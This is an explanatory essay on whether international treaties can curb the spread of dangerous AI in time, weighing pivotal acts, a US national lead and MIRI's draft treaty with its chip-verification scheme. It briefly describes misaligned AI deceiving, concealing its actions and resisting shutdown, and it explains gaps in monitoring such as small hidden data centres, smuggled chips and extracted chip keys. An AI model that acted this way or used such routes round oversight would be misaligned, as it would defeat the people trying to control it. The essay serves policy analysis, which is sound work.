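# Whether international governance is too slow to replace unilateral action against the spread of dangerous AI

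## The dispute and the terms it uses

Governments often control dangerous technologies by signing treaties, coordinating export controls and inspecting one another's facilities. Some people who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic think this approach will fail for AI because it takes too long. They argue that many companies and states will soon be able to build AI that could destroy or overpower humanity, while international agreements take years. They conclude that whoever builds such AI first will have to act alone to stop its spread.

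Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Some people who also complain that governance is slow draw a different conclusion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

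### Dangerous AI and what it takes to build it

The danger at issue is mainly misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would not accept. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a misaligned system might give false information, conceal what it does or resist shutdown to keep pursuing those aims. In the worst scenarios, people lose control of the system, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some call it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction.

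The argument about speed rests mainly on the premise that a misaligned AI system would threaten everyone, wherever someone builds it. If that is true, it does not help much that most developers are careful, because a single careless one could build such a system. People who reject this premise have little reason to worry about how fast treaties are, and the dispute is mostly among people who accept it or at least give it a serious probability.

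Building a more capable AI model takes data, skilled people, compute and algorithms. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models, and also the amount of calculation these perform. Algorithms are the procedures by which a model learns. Compute and algorithms can partly substitute for each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a limit on one therefore lets capabilities grow through the other. They cite a trend in which the calculation needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 3,300 next year and about 40 in five years. A treaty that capped only chips would have to keep lowering the cap, eventually far enough to cover home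 computers.

Most schemes for control still begin with chips, because chips are physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Training a model at the frontier (the most capable models of the day, and their developers) often takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that draw a great deal of power, which makes the work hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips and measure their performance. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces.

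Knowledge is much harder to hold back. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. A finished model is also cheap to copy, although training it is expensive. A developer who publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, can never recall them, and anyone who steals them can use the model without paying to train it.

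### Diffusion and the window

In this dispute, "diffusion" means that the ability to build dangerous AI spreads from the leading developer to others. The term does not refer to how many people use chatbots at work.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe one of its main mechanisms with a simple function. Write

p = f(i)

where *i* is the money a developer spends on compute for training and *p* is the performance of the model that results. Better chips and better algorithms raise *f* over time, and this has two effects at once. A given performance costs less each year, so developers with smaller budgets can reach it. A given budget also buys more performance, so the richest developers can stay ahead. Their illustration is a program that classifies images with 93 per cent accuracy: training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and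 $5 in 2021.

Even if the second effect keeps the leader far ahead, followers eventually reach the level at which AI becomes dangerous, because that level does not rise when the leader passes it. A large lead helps only if the leader uses it, for example to build defences or stop the followers.

The window begins when one actor can build dangerous AI, or is about to, and ends when several others can. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so nobody can say in advance when the window will open. Its end is also unclear because "several" is vague, and the number matters because two such actors could perhaps settle matters by a bilateral deal, which twenty could not.

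Catch-up time, which is easy to confuse with the window, is the time a follower needs to reach the capability at which a leader has stopped, so it matters most once some restraint is in place. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) splits a follower's progress into its own research and the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. In Gan's model, the follower slows down as the gap closes because it has less left to learn from the leader. A leader that halts therefore keeps its lead for longer than the size of the gap would suggest.

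### What counts as acting alone

Unilateral action is a step that one company or state takes without the consent of those it affects. Export controls are a mild form. They are national rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods or knowledge abroad, and a government can use them to stop its firms from selling AI chips to a rival without the rival's consent. Sanctions are more severe, and sabotage or cyberattacks on another country's data centres are more severe still.

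The most extreme form of unilateral action is the pivotal act, a single action, usually done with powerful AI, that would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He uses it to show roughly how much power such an act would need and says that he does not advocate it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who rejects the idea, describes the plan in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* as a single team with a safe and very capable AI forcibly shutting down all rival projects. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many smaller acts.

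Export controls and pivotal acts, the two ends of this range, have different purposes. An export control slows followers down, which lengthens the window and may allow time for an agreement. A pivotal act is supposed to make an agreement unnecessary. Believing that governance is slow, and that a state should therefore restrict chip sales, does not give someone a reason to want every rival project destroyed.

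Not everything a company or state does by itself counts as unilateral action here. A developer that slows its own work imposes nothing on its rivals. It only risks being overtaken, which is the usual objection to restraint by one side. Agreements can also involve force. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its members escalate beyond sanctions to disrupt a dangerous project, even in a country that never signed. The target would not have consented, although many other states would have. Much of the dispute therefore concerns who decides to use coercion and how many have to agree first, not only whether to use it.

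### Four stages and an inequality

Governance "takes years" because several things have to happen, and they take time for different reasons.

Governments must first recognise the danger. This stage ends when the states that matter are worried enough to bargain, and it may be the hardest to speed up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so early action may be misdirected, while waiting may leave people exposed.

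Then the parties must negotiate how large a training run to permit, which research to forbid, who may inspect whom, and what happens to a party that breaks the rules.

A treaty binds its parties from the date of its entry into force, which is usually later than signing because states commonly have to ratify the treaty first. Ratification is the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding on a state.

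Working verification, the means by which the parties check on one another, comes last. A treaty can be in force without it, but rivals who distrust each other would have little reason to rely on such a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why verification starts with chips, the main physical trace of AI development. Inspectors often have to know where the chips are before they can verify anything about their use. If they can account for nearly all the chips and confirm that each is being used for something harmless, they can be confident that no secret project exists. Even with a signed treaty, someone still has to find the chips, gain access to them and build the tools to monitor them.

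Call the lengths of the four stages R, N, E and V, for recognition, negotiation, entry into force and verification, and call the window W. If the work begins when the window opens, governance arrives in time only if

R + N + E + V < W

Suppose, to illustrate the test, that recognising the danger takes one year, negotiation two, entry into force one and verification one. Governance then takes five years, three too many for a two-year window. If governments had instead recognised the danger a year before the window opened, and engineers had built the verification system during the negotiations, three years of work would remain. That would still be too slow for a two-year window, but fast enough for a four-year one.

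The simple sum is a pessimistic estimate because stages can overlap, and work done before the window opens does not use up any of that time. Export controls may also lengthen W, while a published breakthrough or a stolen model may shorten it. Since nobody knows any of the five quantities in advance, the question should be how probable it is that the inequality holds.

The argument also has a gap, because even if governance fails the test, unilateral action could also fail it. A company that hopes to carry out a pivotal act must build an AI capable of it, satisfy itself that this AI is not misaligned, and then act, all before the others catch up. It has the same deadline, W.

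### Too slow for what?

The inequality uses the end of the window as its deadline. People who call governance too slow sometimes have a different deadline in mind.

People who call governance too slow may mean that it will come too late to prevent the *first* dangerous system. In that case, the time left before the window opens matters, and the window's length hardly does, because if the first system is misaligned and its builder loses control of it, the catastrophe happens even if no one else builds one. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous system partly for this reason, and partly because a later agreement would have to control who *runs* the system as well as who trains new ones, which requires more invasive checks. Slowness in this sense doesn't support a pivotal act by the first developer, who is the source of the danger, but it could support earlier action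 by a state against that developer or its chip supply.

Or they may mean that governance will come too late to stop the followers. In this scenario, the leader has built a powerful system and kept control of it, and less careful actors are a year or two behind. The case for a pivotal act depends on this scenario and on the strong assumptions that the first system works as its developers intended and that the next ones will not.

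The remaining possibility is that an agreement arrives in time but ends before researchers have made advanced AI safe. Forming it sooner would not solve this problem. The time the agreement holds (D) must be at least as long as the safety work takes from the day the agreement begins to bind (S). Yudkowsky also argues that joint restraint by the powerful actors only delays the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. Gan raises the related worry that if a pause freezes capabilities while the stock of chips keeps growing, a party that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster the longer the pause lasts. This shrinks the response window, which is the time a state has to act after a rival secretly breaks the agreement and before the breach becomes decisive.

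How long an agreement must last depends on what would end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers, among other conditions, a fixed time limit, a period without AI-related incidents and the creation of a global AI project. A fixed date makes D predictable, but the date may come before S has run out.

### Where the three positions part

Supporters of unilateral action argue that international agreement cannot come in time, so the first capable developer or state must stop the others itself. Supporters of a treaty, including Scher and colleagues, argue that a coalition led by the United States and China could halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every cognitive task) soon enough, and keep it halted until building it is safe. Supporters of pacing, such as Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, would slow the growth of capabilities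 without halting it. They would start with what one company can do by itself and work towards agreement between states.

All three take the danger seriously. They disagree about how long things take and how people will behave:

- How long did earlier arms-control agreements need, from the first alarm to inspections that worked? Were export controls quicker, and did they hold?
- Are governments moving faster on AI than they did on older technologies, or more slowly?
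- How far behind are the followers, and would a halt by the leaders give them more time to catch up or take away what they were learning from?
- Could a company or state acting alone really finish sooner, once the time it needs to build and check its own AI is included?
- If developers and governments come to believe that the window is short, do they hurry, and so make it shorter?

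## The argument that agreement will come too late

Yudkowsky set out the best-known version of this argument in June 2022, in *AGI Ruin*. It is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will kill everyone. In the fourth item, he argues that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. Over time, ever weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's compute become able to build it. His guess at how fast this happens is that five others will have the capability two years after the leader.

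Yudkowsky does not hold firmly to the two-year figure. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from 2021, he said somebody else would build AGI "3 months or 2 years later", and other items in *AGI Ruin* mention six months, one year and three years. Governments could not negotiate anything in three months, but they might just complete a treaty in three years if they had prepared it beforehand. The argument is therefore strongest for people who expect the followers to be right behind the leader.

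He thinks joint restraint by the powerful actors would only delay the deadline, because a pact among them would not stop others from publishing better algorithms or making cheaper chips. Each advance makes AGI easier to build for someone outside the pact.

He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act. He also argues that no weak and safe AI could perform such an act. If a modest tool were enough to stop every other AI project, people could probably do it already without AI. A system that could destroy the world's GPUs would have to find them in homes, offices and data centres everywhere, probably with technology that nobody has invented yet. A system with those abilities could also kill everyone, so its builders would have to make it safe by design because it would not be too weak to do harm.

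### The premises and the missing step

The reasoning has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A misaligned AI far more capable than people will kill everyone, so its builders have to get it right on the first try.
2. Soon after one actor can build such an AI, several others can.
3. At least one of them will be careless enough to build a misaligned one.
4. Joint restraint by the powerful only postpones this unless hardware and software progress stop worldwide, and governments will not stop them in time.
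5. No AI that is weak enough to be safe is strong enough to stop the others.
6. Therefore the first actor to have AGI must use it to stop everyone else.

All five premises are empirical, but people can test only some of them now. They can measure how fast followers catch up with the leader and how fast governments act. The claims about what a superhuman AI would do, and how much power a pivotal act needs, concern systems that did not exist when Yudkowsky wrote. The prediction that someone will be careless is about behaviour, and he supported it by pointing to Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

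The fourth premise has two parts. The first, that partial restraint only buys time, more or less follows from diffusion. The second is a forecast about governments. Yudkowsky supported it with a comparison to gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more infectious or deadly. Governments had not banned this research even after the COVID-19 pandemic. He told people who hoped to solve the AI problem through policy to get that ban first, since it should be much easier. Several readers on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, thought the comparison was weak because it was only one case and because the United States had already denied advanced AI chips to China at considerable cost, without doing anything on that scale about dangerous viruses. One reader added that the pandemic had been terrible for people but had, if anything, made governments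 stronger, so they had less reason to fear the next one.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They show that survival depends on a pivotal act, but the conclusion also requires that the first developer could carry one out in time and without starting a war.

Yudkowsky did not believe this extra premise in 2022. He would have accepted even an AI that could perform a pivotal act with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He still thought researchers were not on course to build one, partly because they could not practise an act such as burning all the world's GPUs. His list explains why he expected everyone to die, and it is a mistake to read it as a plan.

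Other people did treat the argument as a plan. Critch reports in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that he heard it from dozens of people, and that at least a dozen of them meant it when he pressed them. He agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets every other project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first developer must therefore destroy the others' hardware. He argues that a company will probably develop other capabilities before it reaches AGI, and that it can show these to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible and who can then help regulate the technology. He even wants humanity to develop ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies do not plan it.

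In an exchange reproduced in *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that Critch lists the difficulties of acting alone without trying to show that they are as great as the difficulties of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answers that Wentworth is looking only at the act itself. He argues that a project that intends to disable its rivals has to exist for years first, and that it frightens other laboratories and institutions during that time.

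Wentworth is right that international governance and unilateral action have to be compared, since a plan with poor odds may still be the best one available. But the slowness of governments provides an estimate only for international governance, and the comparison also needs one for unilateral action.

### A national lead in place of a treaty

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies a version of the argument to states in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence well before China and use that lead to impose safety rules on everyone else.

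Aschenbrenner starts with military power. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. If AI quickly improves itself, which he calls an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

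This is why he finds the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". Washington and Beijing would sign one only if both took advanced AI very seriously, but then both would also believe that whoever fell a few months behind might never recover. Each would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was about to. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads. A superpower that secretly built more would have gained little, because the other could still retaliate. But if both had given up all nuclear weapons, the first to rebuild some would have gained an enormous advantage. He thinks cheating on a superintelligence agreement would bring a similar advantage.

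If Aschenbrenner is right, a treaty that governments signed tomorrow would be as unstable as one they signed in ten years, so his objection has little to do with speed. People often combine it with the complaint that treaties take too long, but the two problems have different remedies. Early preparation can help with slowness, while instability calls for verification good enough to catch a cheater in time.

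Aschenbrenner's alternative depends on how large a lead the United States has. If the lead is two months, he expects the United States to race ahead without any margin for safety. If it is two years, the United States could stop for perhaps six months at a critical moment, or give much of its compute to safety research. He expects an agreement only once it is clear that the United States will win. It would then offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits of AI, and a promise that nobody would interfere in their affairs, if they accepted limits on dangerous AI. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power.

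A serious problem with the plan, which Aschenbrenner partly acknowledges, is that a country that expects to fall permanently behind has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres while it still can. He writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least at the beginning, and hopes that the offer of a deal will prevent a desperate attack. But rivals who are unreliable treaty partners because they believe a few months could decide everything would, for the same reason, be dangerous when losing. He also warns that China could easily steal the key algorithms from American laboratories unless security improved very soon, which would leave little lead to use.

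According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), most of the technical forecasts it examined from *Situational Awareness* had come true or were on track by May 2026, but governments had not acted on most of the political proposals. The democracies had formed no coordinated coalition, the laboratories had not merged into a joint project, and the United States had loosened its export controls. This is a problem for the argument that a national race is better because treaties are slow, since the race also needs governments to act quickly and together.

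### Whether delay is worth having

Some readers of *AGI Ruin* accepted that someone will eventually build AGI and that many others will soon follow, but denied that this makes delay pointless. One argued that Yudkowsky's reasoning makes it easy to confuse stopping a single company with slowing the whole field. The leading laboratories published many of their most important insights, so each helped the others advance, and withholding one important result would slow everyone down a little.

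Others pointed out that only a few groups were near the front of AI research, and that researchers had missed simple but crucial ideas for decades. If a single group might take a long time to find the next such idea, persuading even one group to be more careful could make a large difference. Yudkowsky had dismissed the value of gaining six months, but several such gains could add up to years. One reader conceded that the extra time would achieve little if nobody used it to work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend), and another replied that it would at least increase his life expectancy.

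The reply is logically correct, because delaying a deadline may be worthwhile even if nobody can abolish it. The value of a delay depends on how long the safety work takes. Yudkowsky guessed in 2023 that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least 30 years, half as long as AI research had taken to get that far. On that estimate, a three-year delay would provide at most a tenth of the time needed. Aschenbrenner, who thinks a six-month pause might make an important difference, should value the same three years very highly. People who disagree about whether delay is useful may do so because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

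In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky says that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5 per cent of humanity. This is a good objection to small measures that lead to nothing else. It has less force against a delay that gives governments time to negotiate, since they could use the extra time to reach an agreement before the first dangerous system appears.

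### The turn towards an international halt

Yudkowsky had doubted for years that laws could help. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he could think of no reasonable law that would delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers. But in March 2023, nine months after *AGI Ruin*, he published an article in *TIME*, which *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes at length. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would track every GPU sold and cap the compute that anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of GPUs, the states in it should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike.

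MIRI made the same change as an organisation. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with proliferation, because the obstacles to an enforceable international agreement were so obvious. MIRI had since become more pessimistic about technical work, having already decided in 2020 that its main research push had largely failed. It had also found the public and politicians more receptive than it expected. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the majority leader had opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

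Under the new strategy, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) described the aim as agreements that would hold back frontier AI for "a very long time", and in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would be enough. MIRI also rejected Aschenbrenner's plan. Its June 2024 newsletter reports that Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, argued that the United States should lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence rather than race to build it.

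Yudkowsky and MIRI kept most of the 2022 premises, including that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, that the ability to build it would spread, and that partial restraint would fail. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky applies the last premise to single companies and countries. He argues that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close it, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI, its researchers would go to other companies, which would also buy the chips. When politicians asked him about their proposed national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules.

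The forecast about governments changed most. Yudkowsky also became less fatalistic about hardware. In 2022 he had stressed that GPUs were everywhere, but by 2026 he was proposing to gather the expensive specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, as MIRI's draft treaty would require. A commenter who had criticised Critch's optimism about regulation in 2022 made a smaller concession in a later review of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, writing that governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI development, though there was still no ban and none in sight.

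The new position also has a different deadline, because a halt has to come before anyone builds the first dangerous system. The time left until then now matters more to MIRI than the two years that were supposed to follow. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away.

Bourgon wrote that MIRI's policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan seemed even less likely to. If governments would not agree to a halt, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Lisa Thiergart, who led MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote. She expected more from persuading the people who run AI laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three years.

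Yudkowsky had left room for this change in 2021, when he said that even a handful of major governments "who aren't willing to start nuclear wars over ..." could not prevent AGI. In *TIME* he asked the nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if preventing large training runs required it. He still thought governments would fail unless they were willing to go that far, but he now thought it was worth trying to persuade them.

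## The argument that a treaty could come in time

People who think a treaty could come in time agree that treaties usually take years. They argue that most of the delay occurs because governments do not want an agreement badly enough, and that frightened governments could move much faster. Nobody can schedule when governments will recognise the danger, but preparation could shorten the negotiation, entry into force and verification that follow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes this kind of urgency, with worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

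MIRI's main contribution to the preparation is a complete draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They say governments are not ready to sign it, but they wrote it so that leaders who become alarmed will have something to negotiate from.

Critics sometimes object that nobody knows what the technical rules of an AI treaty should be. Supporters reply that negotiations can begin anyway, because governments rarely know the rules when they start. Trade negotiators begin with a shared wish for more trade and learn each other's limits during the talks. The nuclear powers wanted to avoid nuclear war and dealt with testing, proliferation and missile defences in separate treaties. By contrast, the governments that began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021 never agreed on what it was for, and it ended up with few real commitments.

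The reply is right about drafting, but a shared aim may not be enough to produce a treaty. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to prevent the production of nuclear weapons, but they reached no agreement because they disagreed about how.

### What MIRI's draft would require

The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The two would form its Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the rules. An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave these powers to a global agency and a 15-member council that decided most matters by majority. In the newer version, fewer governments would have to agree to change the rules. The head of the technical body could also change some limits immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous.

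The draft limits training by counting FLOP. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and training a large model takes an enormous number of them. The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. It assumes that one H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second during training. A training run therefore takes

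t = C / (n × 10^15) seconds

where *C* is the total FLOP in the run and *n* is the number of H100-equivalents. The draft has three bands:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, a million billion billion operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must submit their code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
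- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

The agreement sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already exist when it begins. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them, so the limit is meant only to prevent large improvements to existing models.

Scher and colleagues set the ceiling slightly below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They wanted a margin because algorithms improve and nobody can predict how large a training run has to be before the model is dangerous. This margin shrinks quickly if, as they assume, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A year after they published the draft, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce what had taken 3 × 10^24 when they wrote it.

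Anyone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without supervision. Larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities, but their owners would keep them and could still run existing models on them. By the formula, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the training limit of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the limit of 10^24, so a forbidden run on an unmonitored cluster would be impractically slow.

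An appendix describes how governments might introduce these measures gradually. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. They would then open secure channels between their officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking chips. The full agreement would be the fourth step, followed by a period for solving the safety problems and, eventually, the safe development of superintelligence.

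Scher and colleagues call this sequence hypothetical and put no dates on its stages. This is a gap in the argument that a treaty could come in time, because the draft has a detailed timetable for what happens after it takes effect but no estimate of how long it would take to reach that point.

### Finding the chips

Verification is probably the slowest stage after recognition. Inspectors have to find the chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and check what all of them are being used for.

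Each government would find existing chips by ordering owners to report them and checking the reports against manufacturers' sales records. Other countries would check the government's work using satellite images, electricity data, interviews, inspections and information from whistleblowers. The draft starts with the largest clusters, which can finish a forbidden run soonest and are the easiest to see.

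| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadlines fall at about the time a cluster would finish a forbidden run started on the first day. But the timetable is optimistic. It assumes that before the agreement begins, governments have already located every cluster above 1,000 chips, trained inspectors and prepared buildings to receive chips from smaller sites. The draft is also inconsistent about the smallest clusters. One article gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips, while the appendix allows two years.

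Even if a treaty came in time, it would not reveal chips that a government had deliberately hidden. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into preventing the misuse of monitored chips, stopping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become impossible. They cite Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, which identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and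 a million H100s into China, and those chips would be especially hard to trace.

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By the draft's formula, a hidden site with 9,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about four months. Small secret sites are therefore a serious problem even if inspectors find every large data centre.

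The draft relies on people to fill this gap. A secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, and the draft offers asylum to those who report one, along with their families. A member could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. However, the council can approve an inspection only by consensus (the earlier draft required only a majority), so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building.

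New chips are much easier to track. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on three companies that make the fast memory AI chips need. Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make nearly all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production. China's growing chip industry would add more factories to watch, but a secret factory able to make frontier chips is not feasible today.

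### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must distinguish training a new model from running a finished one. One promising method is to slow down the connections between groups of chips. When many chips train a model together, each group works on part of the data, and after each step the groups exchange corrections to the model, which takes fast connections. Running a finished model needs far less traffic between groups, so slow connections would interfere with it much less. The method would lose its value if researchers learned to train models efficiently over slow connections, which is one reason the draft bans research on doing so.

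Inspectors could also ask a data centre to declare every computation it performed, then repeat a sample to see whether the results match. To do this, they would need a computer that both sides trusted not to leak commercial or military secrets, and none exists yet. Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe needs a shared data centre that both sides trust, as well as special verification hardware in ordinary data centres. Engineers are still designing this hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network cables and captures the traffic for later checks, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

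The most convenient method would be for the chips to report on themselves. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the response times would show its distance from them. It would identify itself with a secret key stored inside it. A government that extracted the key could use another chip to impersonate the first. Existing chips are probably not secure enough to prevent the key from being extracted, but engineers could enclose them in tamper-proof cases with a small secure processor.

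| Method | Estimated time before use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | none | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Register of chip owners and locations | under a year | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Slow links between groups of chips | short, since existing technology needs only minor changes | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
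| Secure processors and cases added to existing chips | one to two years to develop, then a year to make and fit | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| New chips that securely report their location | at least two years, then over a year to replace much of the old stock | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Verification hardware and a shared trusted data centre | a few years | Trager and colleagues |

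These estimates count years of serious work, so the remaining time does not shrink until someone does that work. Scher and colleagues kept a 2024 estimate of two to five years for secure on-chip controls unchanged more than a year later, because they knew of no significant progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but cites an earlier judgement that the most demanding audits, which try to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

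A halt could begin before better verification methods are ready. Under the draft, if inspectors cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner must turn the chips off and the inspectors check that they stay off. Inspectors can do this with today's technology, although the shutdowns would be extremely expensive for companies and their customers. This is the best argument that political will determines how quickly verification can begin. Governments willing to admit foreign inspectors and shut down data centres could have basic verification within months, while those that want to protect their secrets and keep their chips running may have to wait years for the technology.

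### Limits on research

Limits on chips alone would not work for long. With the same threefold gain each year, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans work on better AI chips and training methods that would help people escape monitoring. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

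This ban is hard to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including interviews with researchers, auditors inside companies, automatic review of code, and sting operations, but some are not ready to use. It cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft lets anyone own the equivalent of 16 H100s without supervision.

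Scher replies that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which are easier to detect. He adds that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. He also expects most researchers and companies to obey the law, and guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

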